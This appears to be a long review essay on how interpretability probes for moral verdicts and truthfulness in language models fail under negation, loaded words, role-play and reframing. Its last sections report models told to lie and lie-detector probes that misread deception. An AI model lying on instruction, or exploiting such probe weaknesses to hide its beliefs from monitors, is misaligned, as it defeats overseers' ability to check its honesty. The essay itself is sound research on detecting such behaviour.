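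Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi on the questionnaire that had caused trouble for MoralDirection. Delphi agreed with all the statements in the questionnaire's second part and rejected almost all of their direct negations. It can't have been rejecting every sentence with a negation, because it agreed that it can never be right to kill. On these items, Delphi's training let it handle negations that MoralDirection's users had to handle by hand.

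Delphi was less reliable when a negation was combined with words for possibility. It rejected both the claim that an action that follows social traditions "can never be wrong" and the claim that such an action "may be wrong". One of these must be true, because each is the negation of the other.

Delphi's three labels (good, bad and discretionary) were too limited to handle refraining from a wrong act well. Delphi labeled it wrong to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. It labeled not torturing the person "discretionary" but added the text "It's expected". The two parts of this answer conflict under the scheme above, where "expected" fits a required act and "discretionary" fits an optional one. Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi generally gave firmer judgments about actions than about inaction, and that it gave most versions of the inaction scenarios the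 neutral label. They connect this to the old question of whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. A benchmark that flipped the label for every "not" would count many of those neutral answers as errors.

### Harmful and safe claims

The work of Sadiekh and colleagues is the closest thing to a modern test of moral probes on negation. Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, uses Contrast-Consistent Search to train probes that give a statement opposite scores depending on whether "Yes" or "No" follows it.

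They label claims about social groups as harmful or safe. One pair is "Women are not suited for leadership roles" (harmful) and "Women excel in leadership roles" (safe). Negating claims like these reverses their labels, so the set avoids the difficulty with omitted acts. But the experiment also doesn't test sentences like "She did not harm him".

Each pair yields four scores between 0 and 1. Write s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ for the harmful one. From these, Sadiekh and colleagues calculate two measures:

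Polar Consistency = ½ [(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋)

Contradiction Index = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

Polar Consistency is near 0 when accepting the safe claim scores about the same as rejecting the harmful one, and rejecting the safe claim scores about the same as accepting the harmful one. It is negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one reply and the harmful statement with the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe gives both statements high scores with the same reply. In one of the paper's simulated examples, the four scores are 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89. Polar Consistency is then ½ (0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.001, and the Contradiction Index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89, or about 0.17.

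The first formula in the extended version of the paper by Sadiekh and colleagues has a misprint. Its last factor is sign(h₋ − h₋), which is always 0, so every Polar Consistency score would be 0. The version in the AAAI proceedings has the correct factor, as shown above. That formula gives the printed scores for all four simulated examples in the paper, including the score of −0.21.

Neither measure establishes that a probe detects harm. The table shows five idealised probes. Accuracy is measured using the researchers' method, which averages a statement's score with "Yes" and one minus its score with "No", then classifies the statement as safe if the average is above 0.5.

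| What the probe responds to | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is safe | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Whether the claim is harmful | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Nothing (every score is 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only "Yes" or "No" | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| "Yes" or "No", reversed if the statement contains "not" | 0 | 0 | about 53% |

The second probe has its labels swapped, which the two measures cannot detect. Training could well produce the fourth probe, because reading only the reply would bring the training loss to zero. The Contradiction Index correctly rises to 1 for this probe. Polar Consistency is less dependable for it, because it is 0 only when the two statements have exactly equal scores, and even a tiny difference can push it close to 1 or −1.

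The fifth probe is the most troublesome because it gets ideal values on both measures without responding to harm. It gives a statement a high score if the statement lacks "not" and is followed by "Yes", or contains "not" and is followed by "No". In a pair where exactly one statement contains "not", the four scores always fit together perfectly, whichever statement is harmful. Linear probes can pick up such combinations, as Marks found with "Alice" and "not". Only the accuracy reveals the problem. Sadiekh and colleagues warn against relying on any one of the three figures.

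### What balancing "not" rules out

In the main negation dataset, 52.8% of the 625 harmful statements and 47.52% of the 625 safe ones contain "not". A classifier that labeled statements with "not" harmful and all others safe would be right about 53% of the time, and one that did the reverse would be right about 47% of the time. A classifier with much higher accuracy must therefore use something besides the presence of "not".

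The paper describes every pair as a strict negation, but most of the examples printed in the extended version by Sadiekh and colleagues change other words too. "Men should not show vulnerability" becomes "Men can show vulnerability and be respected", and the safe versions of other statements add "vibrant" or "responsibly". A probe could sort such pairs by responding to approving words, without combining "not" with the rest of the sentence. Of the seven printed pairs, only the one about whether all immigrants want to change a country's way of life comes close to differing in negation alone.

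These paraphrases also weaken another finding. The two measures hardly changed between the "not" dataset and a second one that mixes negations with freely rephrased pairs, so Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the measures are robust to rephrasing. But if the "not" dataset already contains many rephrasings, and the mixed one contains plain negations, the two datasets differ less than their names suggest.

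The control that replaces "not" with "ttt" tests whether the negation matters. The labels stay the same, so "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" still counts as harmful even though the remaining words express the safe claim. With strictly negated pairs, a probe that classified every claim correctly would drop from 100% accuracy to 50%, because each pair would then contain one mislabelled sentence. In the larger models, both measures changed far more with "ttt" than with rephrasing. Replacing "not" also lowered the accuracy of models that had separated the statements reasonably well. Sadiekh and colleagues infer that the probes had captured real knowledge of harm and how negation changes it.

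The probes did depend on "not", but so would the fifth probe in the table. If "ttt" did not take over the role of "not", that probe would respond only to "Yes" or "No", and its Contradiction Index would rise from 0 to 1. So we would expect a large change in the two measures whether or not a probe responds to what the claims mean.

A string like "ttt" may also disturb the hidden states because it is strange. Sadiekh and colleagues tried other replacements, including "moo", "urm", "432" and a row of slashes, which affected the measures differently. The slashes made both measures uninformative in small models. An ordinary word would be a less disruptive control. In their study of negation, Zhou and colleagues replaced "not" with "indeed", which keeps the sentence grammatical and its meaning clear, so researchers could label the new sentence correctly.

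The results also differed between models. In GPT-2 Large, the separation between harmful and safe statements collapsed when "ttt" replaced "not", as it should if the model was using the negation. In a version of DeBERTa trained to detect hate speech, the pattern of scores stayed much the same. DeBERTa is an encoder, so each token can draw on the words after it as well as before it. Sadiekh and colleagues suggest that this makes its representations more robust but perhaps less discriminating. Since the pattern remained without "not", it could equally have come from the other words in the statements.

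### Larger models, modest accuracy

Sadiekh and colleagues trained probes at every layer of nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and seven with 2 to 9 billion. The table shows the share of layers at which the probes reached each of two accuracy levels, for the "not" and mixed datasets combined.

| Accuracy | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| At least 62.5% | 19% of layers | 52.4% of layers |
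| At least 75% | 1.6% of layers | 28% of layers |

The larger models did much better, but probes at nearly half of their layers were still less than 62.5% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B did best, with probes consistently more than 80% accurate. For probes on the larger models that were at least 75% accurate, the researchers report a median Contradiction Index of 0.41. That isn't far below the 0.5 that a probe would get by answering 0.5 to everything, so even fairly accurate probes gave scores that were only loosely consistent with each other.

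The two groups differ in more than size. The larger models are all recent Llama and Gemma models, which read text from left to right. The smaller group includes GPT-2 and several BERT-style encoders, which are older and were trained differently. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from size. Instruction-tuned models also had higher accuracy and lower Contradiction Index scores than untuned ones, which fits the finding that fine-tuning improved truth probes on negated statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus.

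A lenient threshold makes the averages harder to interpret. The researchers compared the measures only where accuracy had reached 62.5%. This excludes the worst failures and a pure version of the fifth probe, which is 53% accurate, but not a probe that combines the fifth probe's strategy with a weak response to approving words.

### The missing transfer test

Truth probes failed mainly when trained only on affirmative sentences. Sadiekh and colleagues trained their probes on nearly equal numbers of sentences with and without "not". Even 100% accuracy on these datasets would therefore leave open the main question about moral probes, which is how a probe trained only on sentences like "She harmed him" and "She helped him" would handle "She did not harm him".

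No published study appears to have trained a moral probe on affirmative sentences and tested it on negated ones. In November 2026, Liga and colleagues surveyed work that looks for moral components inside language models. Most of the studies they describe call a component moral because it responds differently to moral text than to immoral or neutral text, or because changing it changes the model's answer to a moral question. They mention one study that compares moral content with social norms, but none that tests negation in this way.

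The test would need a different design for some recent moral probes. The probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so they have no label that adding "not" would reverse. Negation could even turn a neutral sentence into a moral one, since "She did not greet the woman" may describe a deliberate snub.

The results on truth probes give some reason to expect that moral probes that do separate acceptable from wrong acts will invert on negated sentences. How truth probes handled negation depended on whether the core claim or the verdict left the stronger trace in the hidden states. In moral sentences, a word such as "harmed" probably strengthens the trace of the core claim. MoralDirection's trouble with negation fits this, but that result comes from models with about a hundredth as many parameters as those in most of the truth-probe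 studies, and nobody measured an AUROC.

As a first test, researchers could train a probe on affirmative sentences about harming and helping, then compare its scores for "She did not harm him" and "She did not help him". This comparison avoids hard moral questions. People may disagree about how bad it is not to help, but hardly anyone would rate it as morally better than not harming. A probe that consistently scored not helping higher would have the order backwards under any reasonable set of labels.

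## Do moral probes read a verdict or morally loaded words?

Other experiments can help show whether a moral probe detects verdicts or morally loaded words, even without the missing negation test. The simplest compare a probe with a classifier that uses only the words of a sentence.

### How far word counts go

Reblitz-Richardson computed such a lexical baseline for pairs like "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The classifier received only weighted counts of the words in each sentence, so it could beat guessing on new pairs only by recognising words from the pairs it had already seen. It was right 86% of the time. Probes on the hidden states of OLMo-2 1B averaged 96% by training step 36,000. Guessing gives 50%, so the probes beat it by 46 points and word counts alone beat it by 36.

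The other 10 points may also come from loaded words rather than context. A word-count classifier treats "deceived" and "betrayed" as unrelated, so it learns nothing about one from the other. A language model's hidden states tend to be similar for words with similar meanings, so a probe trained on "deceived" may recognise "betrayed" even if that word never appeared in its training data.

Reblitz-Richardson made the same comparison for three other sets of pairs. The table gives the word-count accuracy, the training step at which the probes first averaged 70% across layers, and their average accuracy at step 36,000.

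| What differs within a pair | Word counts | Probes reach 70% | Probes at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 0.86 | step 1,000 | 0.96 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | step 2,000 | 0.98 |
| A mild word that changes the act's moral character | 0.63 | step 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | 0.59 | step 6,000 | 0.77 |

The probes succeed earlier in training on datasets where the words alone better predict the label. Their final accuracy is also about 20 points higher on the two datasets where the label depends on a single charged word.

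High accuracy after a single layer also hints that moral probes read morally loaded words rather than a verdict. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, each of Reblitz-Richardson's six probes for separate moral concerns was already right on at least 15 of 16 test sentences after the first of 16 layers. One layer allows little computation for working out a judgment, whereas the identity of each word is available from the start.

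*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in probes for harmful requests. The probes relied on trigger words and on phrasing typical of instructions. On familiar kinds of request, classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did about as well as the probes.

### Pairs whose moral difference depends on context

To avoid single loaded words, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which the main action stays the same and a milder word changes its moral character. The pairs exclude 47 strongly charged words, such as "murder" and "torture", and follow four constructions, with 50 pairs each. The table shows one pair from each construction, with the word the dataset treats as moral listed first. It also gives the accuracy of word counts within each construction.

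| Construction | Example | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

Word counts still beat chance because any word that differs within a pair, however mild, becomes a cue. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. In the fully trained OLMo-2 1B, the probe averaged 0.848 over the four tests (range 0.80 to 0.91), nearly matching the 0.858 it reached on new pairs when trained on all four constructions. A word-count classifier averaged 0.598 on the same four tests.

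Something more general than particular words must therefore separate these pairs. The model learns it during training, as the probe's transfer accuracy rose from 0.55, about chance, early in training to about 0.82 by step 9,000. The pairs became easiest to separate in layers 8 to 10, whereas the probes could already read the loaded words after the first layer.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads the moral value of an act from its context. But word meaning could explain some of the transfer. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words, while "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant. If hidden states record how pleasant a word is, a probe could learn this from the motive pairs and then get "safe" and "hurt" right without relating either word to the secret. A word-count classifier can't do this because it has no measure of similarity between words. The gap between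 0.848 and 0.598 may therefore combine the effects of context and word meaning. A baseline built from the model's own word vectors, before any layer has combined them, would help separate the two.

The target pairs are evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that the probe reads only how pleasant the words are. "Hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy", yet the sentence with "hungry" is the moral one. Such a probe would tend to get these pairs backwards, but the probe scored at least 0.80 on every construction it was not trained on. It could still have read a subtler association, such as the link that "hungry" and "protect" both have to caring for people in need.

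Some of the labels also fit the words better than the acts. A judge who frees a prisoner in return for a gift has taken a bribe, whether the prisoner is innocent or guilty. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger may be wasteful, but it's hardly immoral. A careful reader would consider the two versions of each sentence more similar morally than their labels suggest, so a probe can match the labels without matching the reader's verdict.

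Reblitz-Richardson did not test negation or paraphrase. Negation would be a demanding test for these pairs because "He did not give the last loaf of bread to the hungry stranger" keeps every word that marked the original as moral. The transfer result also comes from only one model, with about a billion parameters.

### Why a contrast with neutral text cannot reveal a verdict

The "betrayed" and "greeted" probes have another problem that no lexical baseline can fix. Their labels are "moral" and "neutral", and neither is a judgment of an act.

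Suppose a perfect verdict probe scored good acts +1, wrong acts −1 and neutral acts 0. If half of the moral sentences described good acts and half wrong ones, the good ones would always outscore the neutral sentences and the wrong ones never would, so the AUROC for separating moral from neutral sentences would be 0.5. A linear probe that separated them well would have to give "She defended the woman" and "She betrayed the woman" similar scores, whereas a verdict probe would give them opposite scores.

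If all the moral sentences in a dataset described wrong acts, the labels "moral" and "wrong" would apply to the same sentences. A probe could then score 100% by detecting wrongdoing, any moral subject, or morally loaded words, so a high score would not show that the probe had read a verdict.

The six-foundation study tests whether a model represents care, fairness and the other concerns separately, which is a different question and one this kind of probe can address. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average similarity was only 0.013. The moral directions must therefore share something besides the difference between marked and neutral text.

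That shared part may be how emotionally charged a sentence is, because betraying someone is more upsetting than greeting them as well as more morally significant. The comparison includes only one emotional contrast, sentiment, so it can't show whether several emotional contrasts would share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson named a control that would help, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral versions, but did not run it. If directions from such sentences resembled the moral ones, emotion would be a likely explanation. If they did not, there would be better evidence that the probes detect moral subjects, but still not that they detect verdicts.

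The same limit affects the study's reading of moral dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson generated 300 scenarios in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, and trained a probe for each of the 15 possible pairs of concerns to separate the scenarios from neutral sentences. Each probe's direction overlapped with the directions for its two concerns (about 12% of its squared length, compared with 4% for unrelated concerns). The overlap was nearly equal for the two concerns, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model represents the conflict itself rather than a judgment already reached.

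But no label in this training set records whether the nurse did right, so the probe was not trained to find the model's judgment, even if the hidden states contained one. One would also expect equal overlap if the probe responded to the vocabulary of both concerns, since a scenario about breaking protocol to relieve pain usually mentions both.

The directions also depend on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson derived a second set from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists had written and validated independently. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the two directions for the same concern had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.21. That is higher than unrelated directions would have in a space this large, but low enough that much of each direction could reflect the wording of the sentences. With only five vignettes per concern, some of the mismatch is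 probably noise.

### Features that respond to "morally"

A moral cue can also come from the prompt rather than from the act it describes. Liga and colleagues separated the two with 227 pairs of short phrases that had passed a check based on human ratings. In 80 pairs, the two phrases differ morally ("Comforting a crying child" and "Mocking a crying child"). In 107, they differ by another standard, such as etiquette or prudence, and in 40, they describe a better and a worse instance of something, such as a harvest. They showed the phrases to 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is".

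Before using these pairs, they had searched 14 sparse autoencoders, trained on seven of the models, for features that separated moral from neutral prompts. The moral prompts in that search ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically". They then swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B to see what the features were responding to. The table shows the average activation of 91 such features at one layer.

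| Content of the prompt | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Adding "morally" to neutral content raised the features' activation almost a hundredfold, while moral content without the word barely activated them. When the word was present, content also affected activation, but much less than the word did.

The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 autoencoders. When the prompt ended in "morally", non-moral phrases, such as those about harvests, activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level. The features were about four fifths as active when the prompt ended in "ethically" as when it ended in "morally", about half as active with "socially" and about a third as active with "logically". When the cue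 came at the start of the sentence ("Morally speaking, ..."), they were hardly more active than with no cue, so they respond mainly to the word at the point where the researchers read the hidden state.

A linear probe trained on the same prompts could make the same mistake, because the ending would predict its labels perfectly. The result changed when Liga and colleagues instead searched for features that separated moral prompts from prompts about topics such as etiquette and prudence, with every prompt ending in "morally". They found smaller sets of features, and in 11 of the 14 autoencoders, those sets did respond much more to moral phrases than to phrases about things.

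*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares moral scenarios with scenarios about social norms. It uses a dictionary of moral words to relate autoencoder features to moral concepts. On its own, this method can't distinguish a feature that represents a moral concept from one that responds to the concept's vocabulary.

However, sparse autoencoders give only a partial view. When the prompt included "morally", 13 of the 14 autoencoders captured almost none of the difference between the better and worse versions of a phrase. The models may represent that difference in ways the autoencoders' features miss.

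### Attention heads that judge by any standard

Liga and colleagues therefore relied on attention heads for their claims about how the models reach a judgment. They ran a model on the worse version of a phrase while copying in one head's output from the better version, then measured how far the answer moved towards words like "acceptable" and away from words like "wrong". They had already chosen ten heads per model whose effects stood out on an earlier set of moral pairs. They tested those heads on the new pairs and calculated each head's share of the total effect of all heads.

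If the ten heads were specific to morality, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about etiquette or prudence. Across the 14 models, their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs with "morally" in the prompt, and 0.90 times without it. Without "morally", the heads still had four to five times the effect of ten random heads, so unlike the features, they were not word detectors.

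Liga and colleagues also tested how much these heads affect the models' preferences by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages, which removed any information about the particular phrase. The preference for the better version of a moral pair shrank by a median of 23% with "morally" and 18% without it. On pairs about other standards, it shrank by 28% and 21%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by only about 1%. These heads seem to contribute to judgments of good and bad in general.

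The moral difference between these phrases often depends on a single word, such as "comforting" or "mocking", so Liga and colleagues also tested the heads on 400 scenarios written by others. The scenarios came from ETHICS, a benchmark introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) and designed to avoid ambiguous dilemmas. Half describe acceptable acts ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ones ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms").

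All 14 models gave acceptable scenarios higher average scores than unacceptable ones in each of three prompts, with median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.93. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in average scores by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. The ranking worsened less, with median AUROCs still between 0.84 and 0.87, so other parts of the model must also help to separate the scenarios.

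The heads thus matter for judging ordinary sentences, including in prompts without the word "morally". But every ETHICS scenario involves a moral judgment, so this test can't show whether the heads treat moral judgments differently from others. It also doesn't rule out that the model relies on loaded words. "Smothered" is a strong cue in a sentence about a baby, and a model could get many such scenarios right without weighing the whole situation.

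### A verdict in the model and a loaded word in the probe

Better evidence that models use context comes from pairs whose versions don't differ in a morally charged word. Liga and colleagues wrote 73 pairs whose versions differ only in a number or in a word like "with" or "without". Such a pair could be "Borrowing a car with permission" and "Borrowing a car without permission". In two Llama models, removing neurons that respond differently to moral phrases than to other phrases weakened the preference for the better version even on these pairs. That preference therefore did not come from the moral charge of the differing word.

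They also wrote 23 "twins", in which the same careless or harmful act affects either another person or only the person who does it. One twin contrasts driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" with leaving "your own seatbelt" unfastened. In 11 of 28 comparisons (14 models, each with two kinds of prompt), the models distinguished the better from the worse act more strongly when someone else was at risk, and in none did they do so less strongly. This could reflect a judgment about who bears the harm or a response to words for other people. Liga and colleagues did find features that respond to words such as "child" and "stranger". Language models, not the human annotators, checked the labels of both these sets.

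A model can evidently represent what a judgment is about separately from the judgment itself. Liga and colleagues took pairs of phrases about non-moral standards and subtracted the average hidden state of the worse versions from that of the better ones. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden state made all 14 models judge moral phrases, other conduct and things more favourably. The researchers made a second direction by subtracting the hidden states of phrases about other standards from those of moral phrases. Adding it made all 14 models more likely to classify a matter as moral, but it lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase.

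A probe trained to separate moral from neutral text is built like the second direction, since its labels also mark the subject of the text rather than a judgment about it. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has a direction like the first. Even if there is evidence that a model judges acts in context, a particular moral probe may not read those judgments. The model may compute a verdict from the whole sentence while the probe detects a morally loaded word in it.

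Averaging over tokens can make a probe more likely to read a loaded word instead of the verdict. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a loaded word at token 4, which leaves a trace of size 1 in the hidden states of tokens 4 to 20, while the verdict, also of size 1, appears only at the final full stop. Averaging over all tokens, as Reblitz-Richardson's probes do, reduces the word's strength to 17/20, or 0.85, and the verdict's to 1/20, or 0.05. A probe at the full stop would find both at full strength. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that averaging might be one reason the probes levelled off at 0.77 on the context-dependent pairs, although the model's small size might also be a reason.

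A direction trained on loaded words can respond to more than those words. The sentiment direction in GPT2-small, for example, responded to negation in later layers. A direction learned from "betrayed" and "greeted" might also respond to context at some layers and tokens, but measuring its accuracy on more pairs of the same kind would not show whether it does.

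## What happens when the claim stays the same and the frame changes?

Changing the frame keeps the claim the same and alters the text around it, for example by adding an instruction, a role or a sympathetic narrator. Some probes reverse their scores when only the frame changes, although one might expect a probe of the model's judgment to ignore the frame and respond to "not", which reverses a sentence's verdict while leaving most of its words in place. Whether a reversed score counts against a probe depends on the frame, because people use "reframing" for at least three different changes.

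| What changes | Example | Should a probe of the model's judgment change its score? |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer fits the context | The user declares that today is "opposite day" | No, because the facts are the same |
| The role or instruction | The model plays a flat-earther, or has orders to lie | No for the model's own view, yes for the character's |
| The telling of an event | A killer narrates a massacre in one version and a victim in another | Only if the versions differ in facts that bear on the verdict |

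Telling a model that it is opposite day should not change a probe's score for the claim "The Earth is larger than the Sun." But if the probe scores the reply "Yes" to the question "Is the Earth larger than the Sun?", it could reasonably score that reply as true, because "Yes" means no under the rules of the game.

When a model plays a role, researchers have to decide whether the probe should measure the model's default belief or the character's beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. If the model plays a flat-earther, the output of a probe for default belief should stay the same, while the output of a probe for the character's beliefs should change.

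### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", filled in each possible answer, and took the hidden state at the answer word. They then trained a logistic probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones with no other text in the context. They called the probe's direction "factuality" (their quotation marks) and fitted an "ethics" direction in the same way, using questions about ethics.

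The margin for each direction is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score, summed over all questions. A negative margin means that the wrong answers scored higher in total, although a few large reversals could cause this even if the right answer scored slightly higher on most questions.

They then put a short conversation before some held-out questions. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In two examples, the model replies that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The announcement alone shrank the factuality margin considerably, and adding the two examples made it negative. The ethics margin also reversed. Both margins also reversed in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

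The model's own answers also reversed, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. In the probe's training data, the factual answer was always the one the model should give, so the labels matched both. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe had found something closer to the answer the model should give than to the factual one.

This is the same problem that affirmative sentences cause for truth probes, except that a game takes the place of "not". The probe's output again reverses if the hidden states represent the answer that fits the context more strongly than they represent the facts.

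Lampinen and colleagues applied the same remedy by adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and labelling them by what is actually true. They used the resulting, more robust factuality direction in their later experiments.

### Playing a role in a conversation

The robust direction still reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two of them to Gemma as if Gemma had written the model's side. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows Gemma's accuracy, in percent, when answering questions in each context.

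| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | |
| Chakras | 77.8 | | | 0 |

The probe's margins similarly stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The consciousness labels are open to dispute, since they count "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia [conscious experiences]?" The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and their margin also became negative.

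Several variations help to explain the reversal:

- When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar, so the reversal does not depend on replaying another model's words.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth with the speaker.
- After the chakra conversation, the user said that the model was under evaluation and asked it to review its replies. Once the model had criticised them, the margin moved much of the way back, but not above zero.
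- When the model had merely written a story at the user's request, the scores changed much less. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun had almost no effect, and one about a language model becoming conscious had a little more.

These results would fit a direction that represents what the speaker believes. A player on opposite day still knows that the Earth is smaller than the Sun but says otherwise. Adding opposite-day examples therefore rules out a direction that represents what the speaker will say, but not one that represents what the speaker believes. Someone who preaches about chakras has unusual views on chakras but ordinary views on sound in a vacuum. Two debaters disagree, and a storyteller need not believe the story. Lampinen and colleagues also attribute the changes to role-play rather than a change in what the model knows.

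If so, the general questions are a weak check on the probe, because the character and the ordinary assistant would give the same answers. Testing whether the probe tracks the character's view or the assistant's requires questions on which the two disagree.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 14B answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly without any context, so Lampinen and colleagues could not use it to test the longer conversations. They tried few conversations in all. They tested the ethics direction only on opposite-day conversations, so we don't know whether an ethics direction fitted to both ordinary and opposite-day examples would still work in a role-play.

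A change of context can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer. With no context, adding this direction to the hidden state made the model favour "Yes". After the chakra conversation, adding it made the model favour "No" on questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, it still made the model favour "Yes".

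### A bad probe or a fitting answer?

A probe that reverses during a role-play is the wrong instrument for measuring a model's default belief, even if it tracks the character's beliefs perfectly. The reversal would then give researchers information about the role but little evidence about whether the default belief had changed, since that belief could still be available along another direction.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that truth probes can stay fairly stable when a model takes on a role. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the roles of 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and tested false statements that each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They put the probe's scores on a scale where known false statements average 0 and known true ones average 1. Fine-tuning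 the model on a character's answers raised the score for that character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

The fine-tuned model did not hold these beliefs firmly either. When it was challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" after stating one, it maintained the claim only 14% of the time. However, the role did affect the probe's scores. For all 15 characters, false statements that the character would have believed scored higher than similar ones that the character would have rejected.

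The two studies used different models, probes and forms of statement. Sturgeon and colleagues placed statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own "Yes" or "No". This difference in placement alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with statements in the model's message. Another possible reason is that a long conversation in which the model has already defended a view affects the hidden states more than a description of a character does.

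*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception to see what else they might detect. It used 8,916 replies from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and some in 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false replies shared the same role description, so that the description could not indicate which replies were true.

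The researchers then wrote three tests that set truth against another property:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a false answer is more likely to come next.
- The character's belief: the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

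Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three. Some of the failures therefore came from the training data, since training on better examples produced a direction that separated truth from these properties in the same models.

The compliance test is especially useful because it changes neither what "13" means nor who is speaking. A probe that scores "[11]" higher is measuring whether the reply suits the request. The first factuality direction of Lampinen and colleagues may have measured the same thing on opposite day.

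### Instructions to lie

A prompt can make a false answer the appropriate one by telling the model to lie, without involving a game or a character's beliefs. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False". The neutral prompt asked for an assessment, while the deceptive prompt told the model that it was dishonest and must assess the statement incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the facts.

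| Model | Plain, neutral | Plain, deceptive | Negated, neutral | Negated, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 10 | 94 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 60 | 98 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 16 | 96 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 92 | 91 | 61 |

The table shows large differences in how often the models lied when instructed to, although Long and colleagues describe them as readily following the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 90% of the plain statements and Mistral-7B on only 8%. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B lied less reliably on negated statements. When a statement contains "not" and the model is told to lie, the two reversals cancel, so the answer that follows the instruction is the truth value of the core claim.

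Long and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B just before the answer. The probes could predict the instructed answer under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, and worked best near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the models keep the facts and change their choice of answer in later layers.

The result fits that account but doesn't establish it, because each prompt had its own separately trained probe. Under a deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on that prompt can be accurate whichever of the two the model represents. Probes trained and tested on negated sentences have the same problem.

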